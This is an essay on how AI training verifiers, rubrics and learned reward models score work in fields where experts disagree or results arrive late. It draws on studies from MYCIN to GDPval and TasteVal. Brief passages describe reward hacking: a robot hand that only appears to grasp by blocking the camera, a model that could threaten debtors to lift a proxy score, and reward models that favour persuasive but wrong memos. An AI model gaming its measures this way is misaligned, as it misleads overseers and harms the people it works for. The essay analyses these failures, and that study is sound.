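Supporters of rubrics can reply that an incomplete one may still rank a model's attempts well enough for the model to improve.

A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that training compares two attempts at a time, and that the rubric prefers the better one with probability *q*. Training then moves the model in the right direction a fraction *q* of the time and in the wrong direction the rest, so

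*net progress per comparison = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1*

If *q* equaled the AUC for story upvotes, the criteria model would make net progress of 0.33 per comparison and the full model 0.58. The criteria would therefore provide 57% as much useful signal as the full model, the same as the articulable share. A model trained on the criteria would still learn the right thing, but it would need more attempts to learn the same amount.

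This holds only if the rubric's errors are random. If the rubric consistently gives higher scores for something readers don't care about, such as a lot of dialogue, more attempts won't cancel that error.

The calculation also assumes that the rubric can compare attempts at the same task as well as it compares texts in general. The researchers tested this on 16 tasks in which people had chosen from a group of texts, such as the answers to one question. On 13 of them, the full model picked the winner more often than the criteria model did. The difference was 17 percentage points for citations, 7 for accepted answers in mathematics and 6 for stories.

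A smaller gap did not always mean that using the criteria made less difference to the results. In mathematics, the gap was smaller for accepted answers than for readers' votes, but using the criteria worsened the results more for accepted answers, probably because the candidates were closer in quality. This matters for reinforcement learning, where all the attempts in a group come from the same model and tend to be similar.

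In an early experiment in the study, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. A third of the criteria gave the same score to every response, which never happened with texts that people had written. Direct training did not solve the problem either. The rankings of two separately trained full models had a correlation of 0.89 for responses to different prompts, but only 0.21 for responses to the same prompt. When responses are this similar, either kind of verifier may be ranking them by noise.

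With a more varied set of texts, the two kinds of judgment differed consistently. The researchers collected 18 responses to each prompt from three families of models and added some written by people. On average, the full model's top-ranked response placed above about 70% of the others in the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response placed above only about 60% in the full model's ranking. Choosing by the criteria was only slightly better than choosing at random.

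Across more than 7,000 generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Training would amplify a consistent error like this. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue. It had full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff. Each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

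*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* includes no training against the criteria, so it can't show how far this would go. Gunjal and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues did run such training, but their results conflict on whether the answers improved, and both used language models as judges.

Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of a model on the same tasks, with a different fraction of the criteria removed from each copy's rubrics. Experts who had never seen the rubrics would then compare the copies' work at several stages of training, without knowing which copy had produced it. If the experts' opinion of the work kept rising along with the rubric score, even with half the criteria missing, the supporters would be right that incomplete rubrics are good enough. If it rose at first and then fell, the stage where it began to fall would show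 how long a laboratory could safely train on a given rubric. For legal memos, the test would mean paying senior lawyers to read several hundred of them, which would cost much less than writing rubrics for thousands of tasks.

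## What can a verifier check when experts disagree or results come late?

Asking senior lawyers to judge a model's memos makes sense only if the lawyers can tell good advice from bad and mostly agree on which is which. In some fields experts don't agree, and in others nobody finds out for years who was right. Jason Wei's first condition for a verifiable task was that everyone agrees on what a good solution is. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied two groups of physicists, and only one met that condition.

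### A laser and a gravitational-wave detector

The first group was building TEA lasers, powerful gas lasers that work at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970, and others tried to copy it. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed the builders at seven British and five North American laboratories. He met nobody who had made a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had hired someone from it. Even they couldn't fully explain their success, and one builder had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

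Some of the missing knowledge was mundane. Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode and built one too. Builders also worried about things that didn't matter. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve specified, while another used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

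A knowledge engineer would have struggled to get reliable rules from these people, but a verifier would have been easy to write. A TEA laser either produces a powerful beam or doesn't, and a program can check which by reading a power meter.

Testing whether a laser works would still have been a poor way to learn how to build one. A dead laser doesn't show what is wrong with it, just as a model learns nothing from eight attempts that all score zero. One of Collins's physicists also said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five. At that rate, if each day is independent, a tester would have to try a good laser on 14 days for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

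Collins's other group was looking for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected them with large aluminium bars, which should ring very slightly when a wave passes. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was picking up noise or the others had built bad detectors. To tell whether a detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves strong enough to detect, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. In his book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. The physicists he interviewed disagreed sharply about which detectors were well made.

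Physicists could have written a verifier for gravitational-wave detectors in a few lines, but it would have favored either Weber or his critics, depending on whether they programmed it to pass detectors that registered waves or detectors that registered none.

Some of them tried to break the circle by giving the bars a small electrical push of known strength. Weber's critics could detect these pulses better than he could, but he objected that real waves might look different. Collins thought that this test could not settle the matter by logic alone, since it assumed that the artificial pulses resembled the waves. The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1994) that the critics had several other good reasons to reject Weber's claim. For example, Weber had reported matching signals from two laboratories whose records were about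 four hours apart because they used different time zones. Franklin seems right about how physicists came to reject the claim, but it took them years of argument, and no single test that someone could have automated in 1970 would have settled the question.

Pinch, in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between Collins's two ideas. Tacit knowledge implies that some people can do things that others can't, but the regress casts doubt on whether anyone can establish who those people are. For someone writing a verifier, the two ideas apply to different situations. The laser builders had trouble only with putting what they knew into words. The wave hunters might have been able to describe their methods perfectly, but they would still have had no agreed way to score them.

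Later gravitational-wave researchers partly solved the problem with a method similar to the altered ledger. In September 2010 a few members of the LIGO collaboration secretly added a fake signal to its detector data. Their colleagues found it and drafted a paper before learning, six months later, that it was fake. With a planted signal, the right answer is known even if nobody has ever seen a real one, but the test covers only what someone thought to plant.

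### Scoring MYCIN

People who built expert systems also had to score finished work. MYCIN's builders first asked specialists to assess its advice on blood infections, but the results were hard to interpret because the specialists knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second trial, which solved the first problem.

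A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a hospital's records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the same written summaries. The trial also included what the hospital's doctors had given each patient, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a program. They marked each as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

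| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable microbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| The hospital's own doctors | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Stanford specialists (average of five) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

People usually cite this trial as evidence that MYCIN was as good as a specialist. Ten cases are too few to show that it was better, but its advice held up well. The judges also rejected nearly half of what the five Stanford specialists prescribed, even though three of those specialists had enough expertise to have served as judges themselves.

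In one case, MYCIN prescribed penicillin alone, the treatment that four of the eight judges had chosen. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the microbe, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. A verifier that copied a single judge would therefore have passed or failed MYCIN's answer depending on which judge it copied. Yu and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases and expected more agreement on routine ones.

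The last column of the table is a more objective measure, since it depends on which microbe the laboratory eventually found. But half of the ten prescribers had a perfect record on it, so it couldn't distinguish among those five. A prescriber can also pass easily by giving several drugs at once. The hospital's doctors gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough. Giving extra drugs can be a sensible precaution, because doctors can stop the unnecessary ones later, but drugs have toxic effects. If a laboratory trained a model on this measure alone, the model would learn to prescribe everything. The laboratory could deduct points for each unnecessary drug, but someone would have to decide how many points by weighing caution against side effects, and the judges disagreed about much the same question.

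### Expert comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI used a similar method on a much larger scale for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, journalism and engineering. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done, and a typical task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional and decided which was better.

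These graders did not need a rubric that defined good work in advance, though they explained each choice afterwards. However, each comparison took more than an hour. With nine comparisons per task, grading one model took around 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

To measure how far the graders agreed, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Then

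*agreement = 1 − the difference between the two graders' scores*

Two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on average. An automated grader that OpenAI built from its GPT-5 model agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement, so the grader exceeded chance by about three quarters as much as the experts did.

How serious 71% is depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair really is better, that there are no ties, and that each expert independently spots the better one with probability *r*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

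*agreement = r² + (1 − r)²*

If experts disagree only because they make independent mistakes, 70.8% agreement means that each is right about 82% of the time. A majority verdict from three of them would be right about 92% of the time, so a laboratory could get a good standard by paying for more opinions. But perhaps some experts care more about brevity and others about thoroughness, and neither group is mistaken. The majority verdict would then show only which preference is more common, and more opinions wouldn't make it more correct. The 70.8% figure is consistent with either explanation. Physicians in HealthBench also disagreed fairly often, even when they had a written criterion.

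A company can settle a difference in taste about how its work should be done by choosing whose preference counts, but making that choice can't settle a disagreement about whether a drug will work.

Agreement was also highest on the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's, and fell as the models improved. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings. Training a strong model requires choosing between attempts that are all fairly good, which is where experts agree least.

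In the original GDPval study, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs its own version with models as judges. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single judge with a panel of three in June 2026 and set human professionals' work at about 1000 points. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818. The scale works like chess ratings, so a lead of 818 points implies that the judges would prefer the model's work to a professional's about 99% of the time.

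Epoch AI got a different result when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did worst where the work required judgment or picking up a style from examples. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a November test, including these two newer ones, met the employee standard.

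Both results can be right, because a model can produce better work than a professional on most GDPval tasks and still fall short of what one employer requires on its own projects. GDPval supplies the full context in its instructions and leaves out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) also describes its tasks as well-defined and relatively self-contained. Experts might agree even less about work that is harder to specify. Model judges may also rate work more generously than people do, and nobody can rule this out from the judges' scores alone.

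Artificial Analysis has since revised its grading again. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a scale fixed by setting another AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. The scores still rank models against each other, but they no longer directly show how a model compares with a professional. The company's main index now uses a different test of office work, AA-Briefcase, which has pass-or-fail criteria for whatever judges can check that way and uses comparisons to grade depth of analysis and quality of presentation.

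Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, in which three model judges mark each piece of legal work against 44 to 90 criteria. A separate check covers something lawyers can agree on, which is whether the work states facts that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. One serious fabrication reduces the score for the whole task to zero. Harvey's own studies had found that such fabrications were a main reason experts preferred one of two otherwise thorough answers. The same check could catch a memo on the non-compete clause that got the length of the ban wrong, but it is designed not to assess whether the memo is right about the law.

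### When an expert's judgment is worth copying

Experts can also agree and all be wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and others who make good decisions very quickly. They agreed on two conditions:

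- The expert's surroundings are regular enough that what the expert can observe really does help to predict what will happen.
- The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback, in which to learn those regularities.

Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts don't, however many years they have spent doing so. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to skill, because people can feel equally sure without it.

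Neither condition requires the expert to explain anything. In one of Kahneman and Klein's examples, nurses who cared for premature babies could often tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they knew, but researchers went through particular cases with them and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not in the medical literature. The nurses had learned from the feedback the blood tests provided, and the same results could be used to check a model's answers.

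Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was famous for predicting which of his patients would develop typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. An expert system with his rules would have matched his diagnoses, and a verifier that checked its predictions against what happened on his ward would have passed it.

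Some experts get much better feedback than others in the same profession. Kahneman contrasted anaesthetists, who see the effects of their decisions within minutes, with radiologists, who often never learn whether they missed something. This weakens the case for using a radiologist's marks as an answer key. If the radiologist systematically misses one kind of tumour, a model trained on those marks will learn to miss it too. Marks based on later biopsies would avoid this, at least for patients who had a biopsy.

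When nobody can check the outcomes, experts cannot find out which of their habits work. Rules that describe those habits then have no sound basis, and neither does a rubric that the same experts write or a model trained on their preferences. In that case it hardly matters whether the rules or the verifier is easier to write. The experts may find both easy, because a profession can have clear and widely shared standards that it has never tested. The verifier still measures whether work meets those standards, which may be all the client wants for some purposes, such as getting a document past a regulator.

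Outcome data may be available even when experts get poor feedback. The clinicians in Goldberg's study predicted psychiatric diagnoses only weakly from test profiles, but the researchers had the diagnoses and could have fitted a formula to them directly. Kahneman and Klein similarly argue that clues that each help only slightly are hard for people to learn from experience but can be found by fitting a formula to a large set of records.

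### An estimate that takes a year to check

The company in the bookkeeping example also has to estimate how much its customers will never pay. Suppose 200 customers owe it £200 each, a total of £40,000. A model reads the books and predicts how much of this the company will lose. A laboratory that wants to train the model on such estimates can score them in several ways.

The verifier can wait a year and compare each estimate with the actual loss. This doesn't require an accountant's opinion, but the result depends partly on luck. Suppose each customer has a 5% chance of never paying, independently of the others. The best estimate is then ten customers, or £2,000. A model that wrongly puts the chance at 7% will estimate £2,800. The actual loss will be closer to £2,000 about 70% of the time, closer to £2,800 about 20% of the time, and equally far from both the remaining 10%. This kind of luck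 averages out over thousands of companies, but the effect of a recession doesn't, because it hits most of them in the same year. Training on that year's results would favour models that always predict high losses.

The laboratory doesn't have to wait if it can get old books whose outcomes are already known. But the model's training data may also reveal those outcomes, at least roughly. Given books from December 2019, the model could raise its estimate because its training data covers the pandemic, which no accountant could have foreseen from the books. Old records may also reflect payment habits that have since changed.

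A verifier can also use an early proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the final result. The laboratory might count how many customers have paid within 60 days. This shortens the wait but changes what the model learns to predict. A customer who always pays after 90 days counts as a loss, while one who pays promptly and then goes bankrupt owing a later bill counts as safe. The proxy becomes less reliable if the model can affect it. If the company also lets the model decide how to chase debts, the model could improve its 60-day score by threatening every slow payer, and the company would find out only later how many good customers had left.

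Finally, accountants can write a rubric for the reasoning. It might cover whether the model looked at how old each debt is, used past losses, and noticed that a large customer was in trouble. A model judge can apply the rubric the same day, and the score doesn't depend on luck. But a model can do everything on the list and still give an estimate twice as high as it should be. It could also find a useful sign that no accountant has thought of and get no credit for it.

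| Way of scoring | Delay | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the actual loss | A year | Speed, and reliability in any single case |
| Use old books | None | Relevance to current conditions, and certainty that the model didn't know the outcome |
| Count payments after 60 days | Two months | The difference between slow payers and those who never pay |
| Score the reasoning | None | Any direct link to whether the estimate was right |

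The laboratory can make up for some of these losses by combining methods. It could use the accountants' rubric to score estimates from several hundred sets of old books and check whether those with higher scores were closer to the actual losses. It could then drop any criterion that makes no difference to accuracy, however sensible it sounds. Michalski's group found in this way that the pathologists' rules for soybeans were worse than they looked.

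A business strategy is much harder to score than a debt estimate. Suppose a model advises a company to open a branch in Germany. If the branch fails after four years, the cause may be bad advice or bad management, and nobody will know what would have happened if the company hadn't opened it. The other seven attempts in a training group of eight might recommend seven other strategies, and the company can't try them all. There is also no large set of past cases that differ only in the strategy chosen. A laboratory could score the reasoning instead, but the executives who would write the rubric have had the same trouble learning from their own decisions.

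## Can models learn or write the verifier instead?

Many experts will struggle to write a rubric for their work, including executives who can't say what makes a strategy good. Instead of asking them to write one, AI companies can try training a model to predict experts' judgments, having a model write the rubric, or replacing the judgment with a measured result. They may not need a verifier for some kinds of work, if models get better at it by practising on other tasks that a program can check.

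### Learning a score from comparisons

A learned reward model is a model trained on people's judgments to predict how they would score new work. People usually supply these judgments by comparing two attempts and choosing the better one. The best-known early demonstration is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. It is hard to define a good backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds, but anyone can see which of two clips looks more like one. The method repeats three steps:

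1. The robot moves, at first more or less at random. A person watches pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one in each pair.
2. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the person's choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the robot on those scores, which produces new clips to compare.

The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. A scoring formula that took two hours to write by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

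The reward model turns choices into scores with this formula:

*probability that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))*

Suppose a reward model for legal memos scores memo A at 1.5 and memo B at 0.5. It predicts that a lawyer will prefer A with probability 4.48 ÷ (4.48 + 1.65) = 0.73. If the lawyer prefers A, training widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the remaining 0.27. If the lawyer prefers B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.73. These adjustments balance out when lawyers choose A 73% of the time, so with enough comparisons the scores come to reflect how often lawyers prefer one memo to another.

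Lawyers don't have to explain why one memo is better than another. A learned reward model can also capture things that a list of criteria handles badly, such as a point that matters in one memo but not in the next. In the Stanford-led study, models trained directly on outcomes predicted readers' votes on stories much better than written criteria did.

However, the reward model will use anything that predicts the choices, including length or a confident tone, and nobody can read how it arrives at a score. A lawyer who disagrees with the score can only supply more comparisons, rather than change a line as they could in a rubric.

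The comparisons can also take a long time. Judging two clips of a robot takes seconds, whereas GDPval's experts needed more than an hour to compare two pieces of professional work. At that rate, 900 comparisons would take about half a working year, and legal memos differ in many more ways than backflips do. But a trained reward model can score any number of new memos, while most rubrics work for only one task.

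Christiano and colleagues also found that people have to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, a model learning the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model's scores were reliable only for play similar to what people had judged, and the Pong-playing model had learned to play differently during training.

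New comparisons correct this kind of error, but they don't help when an attempt fools the person judging it. In another of the team's experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. Similarly, if lawyers prefer persuasive memos that get the law wrong, the reward model will learn to score such memos higher.

A learned reward model removes the need to state criteria, but it requires a lot of expert judgment, some of it during training.

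### Bridgewater's investors

A firm with years of decisions on file could train a model on them, as the Stanford-led study did, instead of paying for new judgments. By contrast, a 2026 project at Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, used labels made for the project.

Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six small tasks from investors' daily reading. In three of them, the model judges relevance, such as whether a news article matters to a senior investor or whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are going. The other three mostly involve finding where the boilerplate in a document or email begins. Investors found the tasks trivial but got stuck when they tried to explain their decisions. They counted an article about new tariffs on China as relevant to US markets, but not one about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland,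 though both concern geopolitics and finance.

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not experts. Models trained on them did badly, and many of the labels were wrong. To avoid paying investors to relabel everything, the team trained a model on the faulty labels and ran it on the same documents. Investors then judged only the documents where the model disagreed with the original label.

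This saves a lot of expert time, but it can miss consistent mistakes in the labels. If non-experts always mark minor share offerings as interesting, the model will learn to do the same, and no investor will see those labels.

The team used the corrected labels to train Qwen3-235B, an open model, by reinforcement learning. The verifier was in effect an answer key, so nobody had to write criteria for it. Bridgewater used Thinking Machines Lab's training service, and that company's version of the same account, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, also gives the results at earlier stages. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best of the other models.

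| Model | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Leading models, told only what each task is | About 50% |
| Leading models, with instructions written by experts | Mid-70s |
| GPT-5.5, the best of them | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after a standard form of training | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final form of training | 84.7% |

The tuned model made 30% fewer mistakes than GPT-5.5 and cost about a fourteenth as much to run. Investors had wanted at least 80% accuracy before they would trust a system in their daily work, and only the tuned model reached it.

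Bridgewater concludes that instructions can convey only what an expert can put into words, and that training on labels gets around this limit. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because the experts could evidently put a good deal of their judgment into words. Written instructions took the leading models from about 50% to the mid-70s, most of the way to 84.7%. One useful suggestion from the experts was to sort articles into "relevant and interesting", "relevant but uninteresting" and "irrelevant", because a small company's share offering is financial news but doesn't matter to an investor who follows whole economies.

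The results also depended on how the model was trained on the labels. With standard training, the tuned model did no better than leading models given only the written instructions. The team then made several changes, such as training on the six tasks in rotation instead of mixing them. Leaving out any one of the three main changes brought accuracy back down to between 72% and 75%.

The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that the comparison isn't independent, because both companies have an interest in the result. The leading models also had instructions but no training on the labels. Neither company's account reports how often two investors agree, so some of the tuned model's remaining errors may be cases where investors would disagree too.

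Bridgewater reduced the experts' work by giving them only disputed cases and replacing much of the explaining with labelling. This worked because each answer was short, like the radiologist's marks on scans. A law firm's old memos would be less useful, because a partner may have approved a memo because it was sound or because the client needed it urgently, and the file may not show which.

### Rubrics written by a model

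A model can also write the criteria itself. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested how close such rubrics come to those physicians wrote for HealthBench. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, read 300 health conversations and wrote a rubric for each, first with only general instructions and then, in a separate version, with physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations as well.

| | General instructions only | With physicians' rubrics for similar conversations |
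|---|---|---|
| Physicians' criteria that the model missed | 56% | 41% |
| Model's criteria that matched none of the physicians' | 56% | 42% |
| Correlation between scores from the model's and the physicians' rubrics | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Average score for answers written by physicians | −0.04 | 0.41 |

The physicians' own rubrics gave those answers an average of 0.37. The first two rows are rough, because the similarity measure may fail to match criteria that make the same point in different words. A criterion that matches none of the physicians' could also be a good one they left out. But the correlations show that the rubrics often ranked answers differently, even when the model had examples to follow.

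One conversation shows why. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians noticed that she would be reading the answer while giving birth. Their rubric deducts ten points for advice she could not carry out on herself, such as rotating the baby's shoulders, and awards seven for explaining what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first. The rubric the model wrote without examples has neither criterion. It awards points for listing warning signs, recommending a quick transfer to a better-equipped hospital and giving other advice that would suit almost any emergency.

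That rubric also mistakenly penalises good behaviour in five of its criteria. For example, a response loses five points if it meets the criterion "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The five correct criteria are worth 17 points and the five reversed ones subtract 17, so a judge who applied the rubric literally would give zero to an answer that did everything right. An answer could get full marks by meeting the correct criteria while playing down the urgency, telling the woman to wait several hours and making the other three mistakes. Errors like this may be why the average score for the physicians' answers fell below zero.

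The rubric written with examples is more specific, and only one of its twelve criteria is reversed. But several criteria repeat that the woman must get to a better-equipped hospital, so the rubric gives that point too much weight.

Dhole also used reinforcement learning to train the model to write rubrics more like the physicians'. The training made the criteria more similar to theirs but lowered the correlation between the scores to 0.33, so similarity to the physicians' criteria was evidently a poor measure of a rubric's quality.

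The model-written rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues did match the physicians' in training, but only when the model had reference answers to work from. Both studies suggest that a model writes much better criteria when it can draw on answers or rubrics an expert has already written. An expert still has to write those, and someone still has to check for errors such as reversed points.

Both studies used models well behind the best of late 2026, so they don't show whether the shortfall is closing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from METR's latest tests of abilities that matter for AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is close to writing a verifier, because designing an evaluation includes deciding how to score the answers.

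Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Yet METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Models therefore seem to be getting better at designing evaluations fairly quickly, from a low starting point. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task much like a model judge's.

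Some researchers want models to supply the standard as well as the criteria. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe AI systems that generate and revise their own rubrics as they improve. This would save experts the most work. But if a model lacks the information that the woman in labour is the one reading the advice, neither its answer nor its rubric is likely to account for it.

### Research taste as a measured result

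Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It is a standard example of a skill people learn by working alongside someone who has it. Two benchmarks from 2026 score parts of it, one by asking experts and the other by measuring results.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they were strongly confident in. Even then, a human researcher's estimated rate of agreement was 77%. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' choices on 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals, where guessing would get 50%.

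*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model or predicting which answers people will prefer. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the results, and the model then proposes the next one. It can use one Nvidia H100 processor for up to 40 hours. A program scores the final result, and no one is asked whether an experiment was a good idea. Because the same coding agent always does the programming, differences in the results should come mainly from the choice of experiments.

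Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work on the problems under the same limits, with at least two on each. The best expert attempt at each problem became the baseline. The main measure is

*compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it*

If the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model's final score is lower than the expert's, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. For example, if the expert passed that score after 10 hours and the model needed all 40, the multiplier is 0.25.

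Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, as models have become much quicker at matching an expert's result. Their ability to go beyond that result has grown more slowly. The quality of their final results, however long they took, has doubled only about every 15 months, without accelerating.

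TasteVal measures results, a little like a power meter measures a laser's output. The best researchers might be unable to explain how they choose experiments, but good choices still lead to higher scores sooner. The score also doesn't require experts to agree.

This may be why the leading models do better on TasteVal than on TASTE. Companies train models heavily on tasks with measurable results, so the models may have learned to choose experiments that raise a score without learning what makes a proposal worth pursuing. But the researchers' preferences in TASTE may be partly wrong. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark cannot show whether the researchers or the models better predicted which would succeed. The two benchmarks also cover different work, since judging a whole proposal is broader than choosing the next experiment on a fixed problem.

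Experts still had to decide what to measure in TasteVal. Designing and building each task took about 30 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that are easy to score, usually in under 10 minutes, and left out the choice of which problems are worth solving, which may depend even more on judgment.

Measuring only the result can also miss poor methods. The strongest experts first checked how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was worse at telling a real improvement from luck. TasteVal's tasks also allow original ideas, but a model that labelled 540 of the AI submissions found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either.

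Using TasteVal to train a model would be expensive. At Jaffe and Sherburn's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on one processor costs $100. The experiments for the 64 attempts per task in Mechanize's calculation would cost $6,400, before paying for the models. It would also be hard to tell from a single score for 40 hours of work which experiment was the good one.

In a further experiment on four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from the models, telling them that it existed but not how the program calculated it. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The figures also understate how well the models did, because the experts in the baseline had the score.

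In almost every run without access to the score, the models built their own tests to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the contents of the real test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The models were in effect writing their own verifiers, and the newer model did so more sensibly, but showing this required a hidden verifier that people had built.

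### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

A laboratory may not need a verifier for legal memos if training on mathematics and code also makes a model better at legal advice, an effect researchers call transfer. Transfer would spare experts from writing criteria and judging examples, at least during training.

The experiment with the withheld score offers some evidence of it. Opus 5.0's multiplier was 8 times Opus 4.5's with the score available and about 9 times without it, so the newer model's advantage was about as large when the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. Four tasks are too few to establish this firmly, and a program could still calculate the hidden score. Jaffe and Sherburn also suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly for this kind of taste, in which case the progress would be a by-product of other improvements. METR's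 results on designing evaluations also suggest progress, on a task that no program can score.

Other results suggest that transfer is limited. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. Bridgewater found little improvement between model generations on its reading tasks, where GPT-5.4 cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that the company's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable.

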